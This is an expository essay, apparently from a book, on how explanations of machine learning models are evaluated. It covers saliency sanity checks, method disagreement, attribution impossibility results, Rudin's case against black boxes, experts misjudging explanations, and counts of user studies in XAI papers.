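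Sufficiency and comprehensiveness can give opposite verdicts on the same explanation. Suppose a lender refuses anyone who has an unpaid debt or whose repayments would exceed a third of their income. An applicant fails on both counts, but the explanation names only the unpaid debt. If the analyst keeps the debt and makes the repayments affordable, the lender still refuses, so the explanation is fully sufficient. If the analyst clears the debt and leaves the repayments alone, the lender also refuses, so the explanation's comprehensiveness is zero. Both scores are correct, because the debt was enough for a refusal but not necessary for one, and "the reason" could mean either.

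Another common check is whether the attributions add up to the difference they are supposed to explain. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* points out that methods that force the sum to be correct pass automatically. For the refused applicant in the four-row table, −15 and −25 pass, but so would +60 and −100. *Faithfulness Evaluation for Decoder-only LLM Attributions with Controlled Retained Information* (2026) observes that removal tests destroy more of the input with some methods' scores than with others', and may then penalise a method for the lost information rather than for a wrong explanation.

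A researcher can also build a small model whose reasons for its predictions are known, then check whether an explanation method finds them. *Challenges in Evaluating Explanation Methods for Static and Evolving Data* (Stefanowski, 2026) describes experiments by Guidotti in which explanations that reproduced a model's predictions well still missed relevant features or gave them the wrong weight. Few such benchmarks exist, and a method that succeeds on a small model may fail on a large one.

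### The sanity checks

Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018), in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, tested explanations of real networks without knowing the correct ones. They reasoned that a correct explanation of an output has to depend on what the network has learned. In one test, they replaced the learned weights of trained image classifiers with random numbers, one layer after another from the output down, until no learned weights were left. At each stage they redrew the saliency map for the same picture and measured its similarity to the original map. In another test, they shuffled the labels of the training images and trained a network until it had memorised more than 95% of them. Such a network can only guess at new images, so its maps should differ from those of a network trained on the correct labels.

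Plain gradients and Grad-CAM passed. Guided backpropagation, a variant of the gradient method that produces cleaner pictures by discarding negative values on the backward pass through the network, failed, as did its combination with Grad-CAM. Their maps stayed the same however many layers were random. Integrated gradients gave a mixed result. The ranking of the signed values lost all resemblance to the original almost as soon as the top layers were random, but the outline of a bird remained visible through several more rounds of randomization. This is because the method multiplies each gradient by the pixel's difference from the baseline, so the input image shows up in the map. An edge detector, which finds outlines without using any network, produced images strikingly similar to those of the methods that failed.

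In *Towards falsifiable interpretability research*, Leavitt and Morcos (2020) used saliency maps as a case study in the field's reliance on intuition. Gradients emphasise edges, and edges also attract the human eye, so a map tends to look sensible whether or not it reflects the model. They complained that researchers rarely state what result would count against a method, and that a vivid picture gives a feeling of understanding that nobody then tests. They also criticised research that describes a neuron by the image that excites it most. For a neuron that responds to random static, this procedure may produce a plain grey square, which looks nothing like static.

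The sanity checks have a weakness too. A handwritten digit is the only thing in its picture, so even a random network's map may highlight the digit, which would also be the right map for the trained network. The two maps would then match even if the method had no fault. Yona and Greenfeld (2021), in *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, designed tasks that avoid this coincidence. In one, they combined two small photographs, such as an espresso and a baboon, and trained a network to name the object from a chosen group, here the espresso. Guided backpropagation, which had failed the original checks, now passed, because it highlighted the espresso for the trained network and both objects for a random one. They judged this from example maps, a practice that the original tests had cast doubt on, although they at least knew which object the trained network had to use. They still held that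 an explanation must depend on the model, but they doubted the value of passing, since a test that both plain gradients and guided backpropagation pass gives no reason to prefer either.

### When methods disagree

Someone who can't check an explanation might ask for several and see whether they agree. For *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning* (2022), Krishna, Han and colleagues interviewed 25 data scientists at American technology and finance companies. Twenty-two almost always used more than one method on the same prediction, and 21 had often seen the methods disagree. Different numbers didn't bother them, because they knew that LIME's slopes and SHAP's shares measure different things. By their standards, −18 and −28 agree with −15 and −25, since both pairs put debt first and count both features against the applicant. They objected when the top features, their order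 or their direction differed. One data scientist had seen a bankruptcy count towards refusing a loan in one explanation and against refusing it in another.

Krishna and colleagues compared six methods on four datasets. For a network that predicted reoffending from seven features, 10 of the 15 pairs of methods ranked the features in partly opposite orders for multiple defendants. On news articles, most pairs put fewer than a tenth of their top 11 words in the same positions. On photographs, LIME and SHAP ranked patches of the image almost identically (a correlation of 0.90), but integrated gradients and SmoothGrad, which averages gradients over noisy copies of a picture, ranked individual pixels with almost no correlation (0.001). About two dozen academics and practitioners also described how they would settle such conflicts. In 86% of the responses, they either used an arbitrary rule, such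 as choosing a favourite method, or said they had no answer.

Explanations can disagree without any of them being wrong, but a data scientist deciding whether to deploy a model usually has one question, and these people couldn't tell which method answered it. Agreement is also weak evidence that explanations are correct. LIME and Kernel SHAP both fit a linear model to the outputs for altered inputs, so they can easily be wrong in the same way. *Reckoning with the Disagreement Problem* (2023) proposes training models so that explanation methods agree more, with an adjustable level of disagreement. Users would then see less conflict between explanations, but the agreed explanation might still not be faithful to the model.

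Some of the instability comes from the models themselves. Suppose a lender's records contain both salary and monthly bank deposits, which carry nearly the same information. One training run may rely on salary and the next on deposits, with equal accuracy, and a faithful ranking of the features has to change accordingly. *The Attribution Impossibility* (2026) proves that when features are correlated like this, no ranking taken from a single model can be faithful, stable and complete. Faithful rankings can flip as often as half the time. Averaging over many models gives a stable ranking, but it leaves salary and deposits tied.

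### What attributions can't reveal

Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022), in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, asked what a person can learn about a model from its attributions alone. A refused applicant might want to know whether a small rise in income would increase their score. Suppose the score depends only on income, and is 70 at a typical income and 60 at the applicant's. With the typical income as the baseline, Shapley values and integrated gradients both give income −10, since nothing else could account for the difference. Two different models could fit these facts. In the first, the score falls steadily as income falls. In the second, it falls to 55 halfway between the typical income and the applicant's, then climbs back to 60 at the applicant's. A small rise in income would increase the applicant's score in the first model and reduce it in the second, but the attribution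 is −10 in both.

The theorem extends this to a whole class of methods and models. It covers any method whose attributions add up to the difference between the model's output and its average output on the baseline, and which treats each feature separately when the model is just a sum of separate effects. SHAP and integrated gradients both qualify. The models must be flexible enough to behave in one way near the applicant and bend in straight segments further off, which ordinary neural networks are. Part of the baseline must also lie outside the range that the question is about, as a typical income does here. Under these conditions, for any attribution and any behaviour near the applicant, there is a model with both. A person who tries to detect a behaviour from attributions alone then faces the limit

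$$\text{sensitivity}+\text{specificity}\le 1$$

Sensitivity is how often the person detects the behaviour when it is present, and specificity is how often they correctly report its absence. Each is taken from the model on which it is lowest. Tossing a coin gives a sensitivity and specificity that add up to 1.

This limit concerns the least favourable model, so SHAP could still work well on the models people actually train. Bilodeau and colleagues therefore ran experiments on eight standard datasets, with ten networks for each. They moved one feature at a time by up to a tenth of its range, recorded how the network's output changed, and checked whether the attributions had predicted the change. SHAP and integrated gradients performed close to chance in almost every case. Plain gradients, SmoothGrad and LIME did much better on some of the tabular datasets, but no method did well on images.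 *Evaluating the Causal Faithfulness of SHAP as a Candidate Attribution Method* (2026) reports a similar pattern from interventions on 116 features found by a sparse autoencoder. SHAP was moderately informative about how much each feature mattered, with a correlation of about 0.26, but uninformative about the direction of its effect.

A defender of SHAP can fairly reply that it was never meant to predict small changes and that −10 is a correct division of the difference, but people do use it to predict changes. Bilodeau and colleagues cite a study of cancer trials that took near-zero Shapley values to mean that an eligibility rule had no effect on the measured survival benefit.

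They recommend stating the exact question and then running the model as many times as needed to answer it. This at least partly addresses the problem that nobody knows the one true attribution for a feature such as income, because anyone with access to the model can raise the income and see how the output changes. However, it can take a lot of computation. Suppose an engineer wants to know whether ten pixels that might contain a watermark affect a classifier's output by more than 1% when their values change by 5%. About 20,000 runs would catch over 90% of such cases with no false alarms, provided that the output never changes faster than the input. The number of runs needed grows exponentially with the number of features.

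Positive guarantees also exist, but they tend to hold where people need them least. In a post on a statistics blog, Jessica Hullman describes a 2023 talk by Ulrike von Luxburg about an extension of Shapley values that lists interactions between features separately. For the original loan model, it would give −10 for low income, −20 for high debt and −10 for having both, which describes the four scores completely. The extension recovers any model exactly if it lists combinations of as many features as the model combines. For a model that combines 20 features at once, the list could have more than a million entries, which an ordinary SHAP explanation averages into 20 numbers.

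### The dead salmon

In 2009, researchers put a dead salmon in a brain scanner, showed it photographs of people in social situations, and found spots in its brain whose signals appeared to track the emotions in the pictures. The study showed that anyone who tests enough spots will find some that match by chance. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) argues that explanation research has a similar problem with deeper causes. Saliency maps, probes, sparse autoencoders and even methods that intervene inside a network have all produced plausible explanations of networks that have random weights and have learned nothing.

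The paper adds a small example of its own. A version of the language model BERT with random weights processed 300 sentences from film reviews, and many of its activations correlated with whether the review was favourable. A standard correction for multiple tests would remove this result. Findings that are well above chance but no stronger than those from a random network are harder to deal with.

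Sparse autoencoders provide some of these cases. Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, found that descriptions of autoencoder entries often scored about as well for randomised language models as for trained ones. The random models' entries mostly responded to one or a few particular words and, unlike the trained models' entries, did not become more abstract in later layers. A random model still passes on much of the structure of its input, so a description can be accurate without revealing anything the model learned. Korznikov, Galichin and Dontsov (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, used artificial data with known ingredients. Three of the four leading designs found only 7–9% of the ingredients, even though they accounted for about 71% of the variation in the data.

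*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* proposes testing findings against a *null hypothesis*, an explicit account of what the method would find if the claimed mechanism did not exist. To test whether a finding reflects training, researchers can run the same analysis on copies of the network with random weights. For other claims, they might use shuffled labels or a partly trained copy. Twenty random copies are enough for the usual 5% threshold, because a network no different from the copies would score higher than all 20 only about once in 21 tries. The paper also recommends reporting how much an explanation changes with the data, the random seed and the method's settings.

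Comparison with a null removes false findings, but it doesn't select among explanations that fit equally well. The applicant whom the lender refused on two sufficient grounds is a simple example, since either ground explains the refusal. In a large network, different parts can often do the same job, so disabling one may change nothing, and researchers may find several incompatible accounts of one behaviour. The paper recommends reporting all of these accounts instead of only the one the method happened to return. It exempts exploratory work, which generates hypotheses, and studies of what people understand. Many of the improvements so far, such as random baselines for autoencoders, have been statistical controls of this kind, which is a reason not to wait for better methods, as some researchers may prefer to do.

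### Should high-stakes decisions avoid black boxes?

Since explanations of black boxes are so hard to check, one alternative is not to use black boxes. Rudin (2018), in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, argued for this in fields such as criminal justice and medicine. She reasoned that an explanation that matched the black box perfectly could replace it, so every explanation must be wrong somewhere, and its reader doesn't know where.

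Rudin's COMPAS example is a good argument against explanations that imitate a whole model. COMPAS is a proprietary score that US courts use to estimate whether a defendant will reoffend. The news organisation ProPublica approximated the scores with a simple model that depended on race, and concluded that COMPAS depended on race too. Rudin points out that age and criminal history are correlated with race and could have produced the same pattern, so COMPAS may not use race at all.

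Many explanations don't imitate anything, however. "You would have got the loan if your debt had been typical" is a single claim that the lender can check by running the model. It can be exactly true, though it is incomplete. Rudin separately objects that incomplete explanations may leave out what matters. In one of her examples, the saliency map for "Siberian husky" is nearly the same as the map for "transverse flute".

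Rudin's proposal also depends on interpretable models being accurate enough. She calls the trade-off between accuracy and interpretability a myth, at least for tables of data with meaningful features. On records from Broward County, Florida, three rules did as well as COMPAS, which uses more than 130 factors. The rules predict an arrest within two years for men aged 18 to 20, for people aged 21 to 23 with two or three earlier offences, and for anyone with more than three. Anyone who reads the rules can see that they use sex as a factor and can object to that.

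The comparison with COMPAS doesn't show that three rules can match a large neural network, because by Rudin's own account, experts designed COMPAS by hand, and it would probably be interpretable if its owner published it. Her other evidence is more relevant. She reports that standard and interpretable machine learning methods predict reoffending about equally well. In a project to predict failures in New York's electricity grid, the performance of different algorithms varied by at most 1% on the same data, and her team gained more by using readable models to find and correct errors in the data.

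Rudin, a co-author of the paper by Moshkovitz and colleagues, accepts that there is no known way to design an interpretable large language model. For images, deep learning is much more accurate than other methods, but Rudin maintains that designers can build some forms of interpretability into image models without losing accuracy, for example by having a model reason from similar cases.

There is no interpretable language model, which limits the scope of Rudin's argument, but the argument still applies to a lender, whose data is a table of incomes and debts. The lack of an alternative also doesn't make explanations of existing language models more faithful. Rudin proposed barring black boxes from certain high-stakes decisions, but only where an interpretable model performs equally well, so the rule would not affect most uses of language models. Her weaker proposal was to require any organisation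 that introduces a black box to report how accurate interpretable methods are on the same task. A bank would then have to try a simple scorecard before claiming that it needed something more complicated.

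## Why might the builders of a system be poor judges of its explanations?

A lender that takes Rudin's advice and replaces its black box with a scorecard still has to decide whether applicants can follow the scorecard. If the people who wrote it make that decision, they will probably find it easy to follow. Miller, Howe and Sonenberg (2017), in *Explainable AI*, argued that much of XAI leaves this decision to the experts who understand a model best, and that doing so is likely to fail in many cases.

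The subtitle of Miller and colleagues' paper, *Beware of Inmates Running the Asylum*, comes from a book by Alan Cooper about why so much software frustrates its users. In their summary, Cooper argues that programmers make the design decisions instead of interaction designers, who specialise in how people use a product. The programmers end up designing software for themselves. Miller and colleagues call their title tongue-in-cheek but insist that the parallel is real, and they include themselves in the criticism, writing that "most of us as AI researchers are building explanatory agents for ourselves".

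The problem is worse for XAI than for ordinary software because users may not notice a bad explanation. Someone who can't find the print button knows that the program isn't working for them. An applicant who gets a plausible but false reason for a refusal may accept it and not complain, so the designer doesn't learn that the explanation was wrong.

### Designing explanations and judging them

The charge concerns both how explanations are designed and who judges them. Suppose the lender's engineer decides to send refused applicants a list of SHAP values because she would want to see one herself. She shows the list to two colleagues, who find it clear, and the lender starts sending it out. Experts have designed the explanation for people like themselves and judged it on behalf of people who aren't experts.

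Engineers can make two separate mistakes: designing an explanation for themselves, and relying on their own opinion of whether it works. An engineer might design for herself but test the result on applicants, and she would then discover that they didn't understand it. Or she might read the psychological research on explanation and design carefully for applicants, but still judge the result herself. Relying on expert judgement seems the more serious mistake, because it removes the step that would expose a bad design.

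Miller and colleagues argue that designers should start from what philosophers, psychologists and cognitive scientists already know about how people explain things to each other, and that researchers should evaluate explanations with data from human behaviour. Ribeiro and colleagues, who introduced LIME, did only the second. They started from their own understanding of what people need, but developed that understanding through a series of experiments on people. Miller and colleagues call the work remarkable, but say that many researchers won't be able to do the same and should borrow from social science instead.

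### The 2017 scan

To test their suspicion, Miller and colleagues scored the papers on a reading list. The organisers of an XAI workshop at IJCAI, a large AI conference, had asked people in the field to send in related work, and by 16 May 2017 their website listed 23 articles. Miller and colleagues had contributed none of them. They left out one, a survey of psychological research on explanation, and judged five others to be off topic. That left 17 papers:

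| Question | Result |
|---|---|
| Does the paper draw on social science about explanation? | 11 cite none, 4 cite some, 1 builds on it, 1 unclear |
| Does its evaluation use data from human behaviour? | 10 no, 4 yes, 3 have nothing to evaluate |

The only paper that built on social science was a survey article, with no method of its own to test. The paper-by-paper scores in the appendix also show that none of the 17 papers both drew on social science and used human data, the two things Miller and colleagues ask for. The four papers that used human data, including the LIME paper, cited no social science about explanation. The five that drew on social science either tested nothing on people or had nothing to test.

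This is very little evidence, as Miller and colleagues acknowledge. They call the survey "merely illustrative" and not even close to comprehensive, though they add that it matches their wider reading. The list consisted of whatever papers people chose to send in, so it wasn't a random sample of the field. Even if the 14 papers with something to evaluate had been a random sample, 4 out of 14 would be compatible with a true share anywhere between about 8% and 58%. The scan also measured only how often researchers consulted other people or other disciplines. It can't show that experts judge explanations badly, because a researcher who consulted nobody might still have produced a good explanation.

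Later accounts have made the scan sound harsher than it was. In *Fewer Than 1% of Explainable AI Papers Validate Explainability with Humans*, Suh, Hurley and colleagues (2025) say it covered 23 papers published at the workshop, none of which included empirical testing. But the papers came from a reading list that went back to 1991, and five of them, including one that was off topic, did use human data. Suh and colleagues' case doesn't depend on the scan, because they also made a far larger count of their own.

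### What could mislead an expert

Miller and colleagues say little about why people who understand a model would be bad at judging its explanations. One possibility is that experts fill gaps in an explanation from what they already know. If the lender's letter reads "credit history: −12", the engineer knows that credit history is the number of months since the applicant opened their oldest account, and that −12 is the difference in points from a typical applicant, on a scale where 55 is a pass. She may not notice that the letter leaves all this out. The applicant might reasonably take the line to mean twelve missed payments.

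Similarly, many papers on *formal specifications*, which state in mathematical logic what a robot or program must do, present these formulas as understandable to people. Siu, Leahy and Mann (2023), in *STL*, quote one that combines three similar clauses. The first, $G_{[470,491]}(z<1.69)$, means that the quantity z must stay below 1.69 from time 470 to time 491. Siu and colleagues point out that researchers translate these formulas into English by hand when they write them up. A user of the system might get only the formula, without that translation.

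An explanation can also seem good because it agrees with what the expert expected. The engineer thinks that debt ought to matter, sees debt at the top of the list, and concludes that the explanation method works. Many practitioners in the survey by Moshkovitz and colleagues rely on this kind of check against expert knowledge. However, an unfaithful explanation passes the check if it names a sensible reason. If the model has learned something foolish, the expert may reject a faithful explanation because they mistake the model's fault for a fault in the explanation.

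Finally, people who invent a method want it to work. They choose the example pictures, the rival method and the questions for the test subjects, and these choices can favour their method even if the inventors are honest. The evidence for this is indirect. Suh and colleagues read the 128 papers in their collection that tested explanations on people, and many of the tests were easy to pass. Some only asked participants a yes-or-no question about whether the method was explainable. Others compared the method's explanation with an obviously worse one, such as one with grammatical errors. Many papers didn't disclose how the participants were connected to the researchers, and 13 didn't report the number of participants. Wishful thinking could explain these weak tests, but so could a lack of training in running experiments on people. A company that sells the system also has its own reasons to approve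 of its explanations.

### Data scientists with flawed data

The most detailed study of experts is *Interpreting Interpretability*, by Kaur, Nori and colleagues (2020). They interviewed six data scientists at a large technology company about problems in their work, then planted six such problems in a well-known dataset from the 1994 US census, which a model used to predict whether a person earned more than $50,000 a year. For example, they replaced the ages of 10% of the high earners with the average, 38, as a careless analyst might do with missing values. This made the model unusually likely to predict a high income for people aged exactly 38.

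Eleven data scientists then explored the data and the model while Kaur and colleagues watched. Five used SHAP to explain a model made of decision trees. Six used a *generalized additive model* (GAM), an interpretable model that adds up a separate curve for each feature, which a person can inspect one at a time. Everyone had a printed tutorial. The researchers asked questions that led participants toward each planted problem, and gave credit for any sign of confusion or suspicion.

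On average, the participants noticed 2.5 of the six problems. Ten of the eleven realised that a model trained on 1994 data might not work today, and eight saw that 20 misclassified people were too few to show them how to improve the model. They did much worse on the four problems hidden in particular features, noticing them in only 11 of 44 chances. Four people were suspicious of the spike at 38, and only one noticed that "Federal Employee", "Federal Worker" and "Federal Govt" were the same category. Yet participants rated their confidence that they understood the charts at an average of 5.6 out of 7.

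The participants' comments suggest how this happened. One saw the spike at 38 and said, "Not sure why, but the explanation clearly shows it... makes sense." Another trusted SHAP because it was publicly available and so "must be doing something right". An expert can also go wrong by taking a tool's popularity as evidence that somebody else has checked it.

Kaur and colleagues followed this with a survey of 197 people with experience of machine learning, to test whether people accept an explanation because it fits a story they can tell. About half saw the real charts. The others saw charts with the feature names rearranged so that the least important features appeared to be the most important, and vice versa. People who saw the false charts had less confidence in the model, but they rated the explanations as no less reasonable and the model as no less ready to use. One of them found that it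 "makes actual sense" for a married, white, college-educated person in a full-time private-sector job to have a high income. That is plausible, but the charts gave no grounds for thinking that the model made its predictions that way.

Even with the real charts, people supplied their own explanations. One respondent approved of the model's higher predictions for widowed people, reasoning that they are more likely to inherit assets. Kaur said in MIT Technology Review's *Why asking an AI to explain itself can make things worse* (2020) that she was particularly surprised to see people invent narratives to justify oddities in the data. Few respondents could say what the charts showed. When Kaur and colleagues asked what the score on the axis of a local explanation meant, 5.6% described it accurately and another 16.4% were partly accurate.

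The survey also contains evidence in favour of experts. People who had used machine learning for longer read the charts more accurately and were less willing to put the model to use. Those who were more confident that they understood the charts also tended to read them better (a correlation of 0.49). But experience did not guarantee that people would spot problems. A respondent with four years of experience saw no red flags in the false charts, while one with two months worried about a spike in the late thirties.

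No group worked without an explanation tool, so the study can't show that the tools made anyone worse at finding problems. The choice of tool did matter in the survey, where GAM users answered more questions correctly than SHAP users and trusted the model less when the charts were false.

### When creators and consumers disagree

The people in Kaur's study read explanations that others had designed, but designers can also misjudge how readers will take an explanation. Some researchers call this the gap between the creators and the consumers of explanations. For example, MIT Technology Review reports that Uber put a screen in a self-driving test car that showed passengers the car's view of the street, with hazards in orange and red and safe zones in blue, apparently to reassure them. One researcher who rode in the car found that the alien-looking picture made the ride feel stranger.

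*Can AI Help Explain AI?* (2026) cites a more systematic example, an experiment with 96 students on a university AI course and 53 online workers who reported no knowledge of AI or programming. They watched videos of three robots crossing a field of rolling boulders and a river of lava to fetch food for stranded explorers. The robots made the same moves and differed only in what they displayed. One gave reasons in ordinary language, such as that it was waiting for a gap between the boulders. Another only announced its moves. The third showed a column of unlabelled numbers, which were the program's estimates of the value of each possible move.

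Participants ranked the robots on qualities such as intelligence and understandability. The robot that gave reasons did best overall in both groups. The students found the robot with the numbers harder to understand than the one that announced its moves, but ranked it as more intelligent. Many assumed that an algorithm produced the numbers, and that they could use the numbers to find faults if the robot failed. A few worked out that each number stood for a move and that the robot chose the highest. Even they couldn't have learned why the program valued one move over another, because the numbers don't contain that information. Some people without an AI background took their own inability to understand the numbers as a sign that the robot was intelligent.

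This is fairly good evidence that technical knowledge can make people see more in an explanation than it contains. The students knew that numbers like these are often useful, and assumed that these were too. But the experiment measured only people's impressions, not whether they could predict a robot's behavior or repair it. The groups also differed in more than their knowledge of AI, since one was made up of university students and the other of people doing paid online tasks. The students might go on to build AI systems, but they weren't builders yet.

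The researchers' own mistake may be more relevant to the 2017 charge than the students' rankings. They had included the announcements and the numbers as comparisons that should explain nothing, but both groups found uses for them. People without an AI background liked hearing "I will move right" from a robot that then moved right, because it confirmed that the machine was working properly. The researchers specialized in how people understand AI, but they still failed to predict how people would use these explanations, and found out by asking them.

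### Experts against novices

Naqvi, Balaji and colleagues (2026), in *From Curiosity to Caution*, compared 12 expert data scientists with 11 novices. Each participant used SHAP charts to explore a model of who survived the sinking of the Titanic, then answered ten multiple-choice questions about the model's outputs. The novices averaged 80.9% and the experts 74.2%. The two groups were almost equally confident, with the novices at 5.95 out of 7 and the experts at 6.1.

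The difference is less than one question out of ten, and scores varied so much within each group that it could easily be chance. The study suggests that expertise gave no large advantage, but it doesn't show that novices understand models better. Naqvi and colleagues attribute the result to working style more than ability. Novices went through every chart, asked what the colours and axes meant, and checked the charts again before answering. Experts read the tutorial, studied one representative chart and skimmed the similar ones.

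The experts in this study were suspicious of the explanations, whereas many of the data scientists in Kaur's study had trusted them too much. The experts asked how SHAP calculated its values, and several preferred to write their own code. One said, "once I look at explanations I try to justify it against my intuition". This check protects experts from accepting absurd explanations, but it also makes their own intuition the standard for judging them. Several experts noticed signs in the explanations that the model relied too much on unusual cases, but they blamed SHAP. Only two of the twelve correctly traced such problems to the data and the model.

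"Expert" and "novice" are relative terms here. Naqvi and colleagues tested participants' knowledge of AI and classed those who scored 67% or more as experts and those who scored 33% to 66% as novices. They then checked each result in an interview and, in rare cases, reclassified someone. All 23 participants were between 21 and 30 years old, and nearly all had postgraduate degrees. The novices were early-stage data scientists, and the experts were not veterans. The study gives little evidence of how either group would compare with someone who had been refused a loan.

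### The overconfident experts

None of the experts in these studies had built the model or the explanation method they were shown. Suh and colleagues write that domain experts can be "vastly overconfident" in their understanding of explanation methods they helped to create, but the experiment they cite, by Siu and colleagues on formal specifications, doesn't test that claim.

Siu and colleagues asked 62 people to check rules for a robot team playing capture the flag on a grid. For each set of rules, participants decided whether a team that obeyed it would always win, might lose, or could make no plan. Depending on the question, the rules appeared as logical formulas, indented English or decision trees. Each person answered 30 questions and earned money for correct answers.

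The average score was 45%. Half of the rule sets were valid, so answering "always wins" every time would have scored about 50%. Participants tended to approve whatever they saw, and were wrong more often than right about rules that allowed the team to lose. They preferred the English version but did no better with it, so their preference was a poor guide to how well the format worked for them.

Thirteen of the participants were familiar with formal methods. They tended to score somewhat higher, but they were very confident in both their right and wrong answers, which is the finding behind the phrase "vastly overconfident". However, Siu and colleagues had looked for experts by writing to formal methods research groups other than their own. They created the game scenarios for the experiment and treated every participant as new to the task. Nothing in the paper suggests that the experts had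 helped to create what they were judging. The slip is surprising, since Siu co-wrote both papers.

The experiment does support the narrower claim that specialists can be too sure of their reading of a notation they know well. In an MIT News article (2023), Siu suggests that researchers confuse whether a formula has a precise meaning with whether people can understand it. He also concedes that people who work on formal methods don't normally do this kind of checking. Siu and colleagues repeated the 2017 scan for their own field and found the same neglect. Of 25 papers that claimed people could interpret formal specifications, three cited relevant social science and none had tested the claim on people other than the authors.

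None of these studies directly tested builders' judgment by asking the inventors of several explanation methods to predict how well users would understand each one, including their own, and comparing the predictions with the users' results. One reason may be that researchers seldom use AI experts as subjects when they study transparency. *Explanation User Interfaces* (2025), a literature review, found almost none in such studies. The case against builders therefore rests on an inference. If data scientists misread other people's explanations and stay confident, the people who made the explanations may well do the same, and they have the added disadvantage of wanting their explanations to be good. The inference is reasonable but not conclusive, because builders know things about their systems that Kaur's participants didn't.

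### Where builders are the right judges

When engineers design explanations for their own debugging, they are the intended readers. MYCIN's explanations started this way, and engineers used integrated gradients to find the design flaw in the network that screened molecules. MIT Technology Review describes developers who first train a simple, readable model to uncover errors in their data, then train a more accurate black box on the corrected version. Engineers who are debugging can also check whether a repair works. But when Kaur and colleagues asked participants to find errors in data, the participants missed most of them. Explanations for builders therefore also need to be tested on builders, rather than judged only by their inventors.

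Builders are also better placed than anyone else to notice some kinds of false explanation. If a refusal letter cites employment stability but the model has no such input, the lender's engineer can spot the error and the applicant can't. This advantage shrinks as models grow, because even the builder of a large neural network has to run tests to find out whether an explanation is faithful, but those tests still require an expert. Lay users can't take over this checking because, as Miller and colleagues report from psychology, people don't judge an explanation mainly by how likely it is to be true. Applicants can show whether they understand a letter and know what to do next, but they would probably accept employment stability as the reason even though the model didn't use it.

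Miller and colleagues ask for less than their title suggests, since they don't expect every XAI paper to include an experiment on people. They accept *proxy studies*, which measure some stand-in for human understanding, such as the length of an explanation, especially for methods in early development. They also think purely computational problems are worth studying, and they acknowledge that good experiments on people take a lot of time and effort. Suh and colleagues are stricter. They compare explanation methods to drugs, which no company would distribute on laboratory evidence alone, but they make an exception for scientific research where specialists can check a discovery directly.

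Miller and colleagues don't say when early development ends. For SHAP it had surely ended by 2020, when the method was publicly available and widely used. Yet that year Kaur and colleagues wrote that there had been little evaluation of whether such tools helped the data scientists who relied on them.

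## What does the field publish, and how does it test its explanations?

The 2017 scan was too small to show how often XAI researchers test their explanations on people, but several groups have since made larger counts. Their results range from under 1% to 22%. Knowing what can count as a test helps explain that range.

### Three levels of evaluation

Many researchers classify evaluations using a scheme that Doshi-Velez and Kim proposed in *Towards A Rigorous Science of Interpretable Machine Learning* (2017). In *application-grounded evaluation*, the intended users do the real task. A lender might have its loan officers decide applications with and without explanations, and count how many bad loans they approve. In *human-grounded evaluation*, people do a simplified task that keeps the essence of the real one. Volunteers with no banking experience could read an explanation of one refusal and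 then predict the lender's decision on another applicant. In *functionally grounded evaluation*, the researcher tests explanations without human participants by computing, for example, the number of features in the explanation or one of the measures of faithfulness.

Doshi-Velez and Kim suggest three exercises for the simplified tasks. People can choose the better of two explanations, predict the model's output for a given input (*forward simulation*), or say what would have to change for the model to give a different output (*counterfactual simulation*). Choosing between explanations only measures how good they seem, whereas the researcher can check answers to the two simulation exercises by running the model.

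Computed measures take little time or money, but they need support from the other levels. If experiments show that applicants understand letters with three reasons better than letters with ten, a lender can reasonably judge later letters by counting their reasons. Without such experiments, no one knows whether a shorter explanation is easier to understand. Doshi-Velez and Kim therefore consider computed measures most appropriate after tests on people have validated them, though they also accept them for immature methods and where an experiment would be unethical.

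They hoped researchers would build a large table of real tasks and explanation methods, showing how well each method had worked on each task, and use it to predict which methods would suit a new task. Researchers would have to run a separate experiment to fill each cell. Nine years later, Moshkovitz and colleagues still describe the kinds of evaluation as separate silos, in which researchers improve computed scores without checking whether a better score makes an explanation more useful.

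### Counting the tests

Moshkovitz and colleagues collected 617 papers on explainability from three leading machine learning conferences (NeurIPS, ICML and ICLR) in 2023 and 2024. They had Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash, an AI model, answer 20 yes-or-no questions about what each paper claimed. According to its answers, 77% of the papers proposed a new method as their main contribution, and 11% contained a formal definition of interpretability or explainability. Fifty-six percent claimed to test faithfulness and 11% claimed to include a user study, so about a third or more claimed to do neither.

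Using an AI model made the count easy, but the researchers did little to check its accuracy. They answered 25 randomly chosen questions themselves and agreed with the model on 22 (88%). With a sample this small, the true agreement rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 70% to 96%. The checks were also spread over 20 different questions, so the one about user studies may have been checked once or not at all. Because user studies are rare, the 11% figure would be much too high if the model wrongly found them in even a few percent of the papers. The similar shares across conferences (9% to 11%) don't rule out this error, because the model could have made it consistently.

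In the same team's survey of 34 researchers and practitioners, 15 (44.1%) said they did not know how to check an explanation's quality. The same number had trouble understanding the results or explaining them to end users, and only four had run a user study. More of them had chosen a method because it was easy to implement (18 people) or popular (16) than because rigorous research backed it (10). Even so, 26 of the 34 said the method had helped them significantly or moderately. Moshkovitz and colleagues warn that people with good experiences may have been more likely to respond. These reports of being helped are also hard to assess because so many respondents did not know how to check the explanations.

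Moshkovitz and colleagues conclude that the field should put definitions and evaluation ahead of new methods. They consider the objection that deep learning also advanced by trial and error, long before anyone had a theory of it. They reply that deep learning had benchmark scores to show whether a new method was an improvement, and that XAI has no comparable measure. The lack of one is a good reason to want better tests, but it seems a weaker reason to want formal definitions first, since researchers could score image classifiers without agreeing on a definition of vision.

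*From Anecdotal Evidence to Quantitative Evaluation Methods* (Nauta, Trienes and colleagues, 2022), an earlier review, found about twice as many user studies. It covered 312 papers that introduced an explanation method at 12 AI conferences between 2014 and 2020. A third of the papers relied only on anecdotal evidence, meaning a few examples that looked convincing. A measure of quality appeared in 58% of the papers, and a user study in 22%. Domain experts took part in only 23% of those user studies, so roughly one paper in twenty tested explanations with real users on real tasks. Over the years, fewer papers relied on anecdotes alone, but the share with user studies stayed at around 20%. Papers measured plausibility, or how well an explanation fits what people already believe, more often than faithfulness, and it was one of the two most commonly measured properties.

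The largest count, by Suh and colleagues, gives by far the lowest share of papers that include an evaluation with people. They searched Scopus, a research database, and found 18,254 papers on explainable AI from about a decade. In 253 of them, the title or abstract contained a phrase that suggested a test on people. Three researchers read each of these papers, discarded 16 as off topic, and found an evaluation with people in 128, or 0.7% of the 18,254.

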